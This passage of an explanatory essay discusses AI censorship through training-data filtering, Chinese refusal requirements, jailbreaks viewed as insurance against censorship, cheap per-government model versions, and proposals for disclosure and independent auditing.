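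According to press reports, Chinese companies already filter politically "problematic" material from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. Regulators there reportedly also require a set of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse to answer, roughly half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Some Western models also give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, an unintended effect of learning from public text shaped by censorship.

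Some libertarians regard jailbreaks as a kind of insurance, like the VPNs people use to get around internet blocks. Removing an event from the training data also removes that insurance, because a jailbreak can make a model discuss an event it has learned to avoid, but not one it never learned about. Users could still give the model a document about the event if they knew something was missing and could find the document.

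Ball and Hackemann consider several replies. Governments that want to censor AI have other means, and China already keeps Western models out of its market. Only well-funded organisations can afford to filter from scratch. In democracies, courts and laws such as the European Union's AI Act offer some protection. These replies are reasonable but incomplete. The law is little help when the state is the censor, and in the United States the Constitution may even protect a company that slants its own model.

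GRAM weakens the reply about cost. If one training run can produce 16 versions of a model, a company could cheaply sell each government a version without the subjects it dislikes. This might also reduce a different harm that Ball and Hackemann describe, in which a company applies the strictest country's rules to everyone to avoid the expense of regional versions.

They don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards can also do serious harm. They propose that companies disclose their training data and methods, at least to independent auditors, and that researchers build broad tests for suppressed information that work without a company's cooperation. They also want enough competing models to give users a real choice. Disclosure would be a considerable change for filtering in particular, because developers have given so few details of what their filters remove that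 an outsider could not tell a filter that covers only weapons from one that also covers politics.
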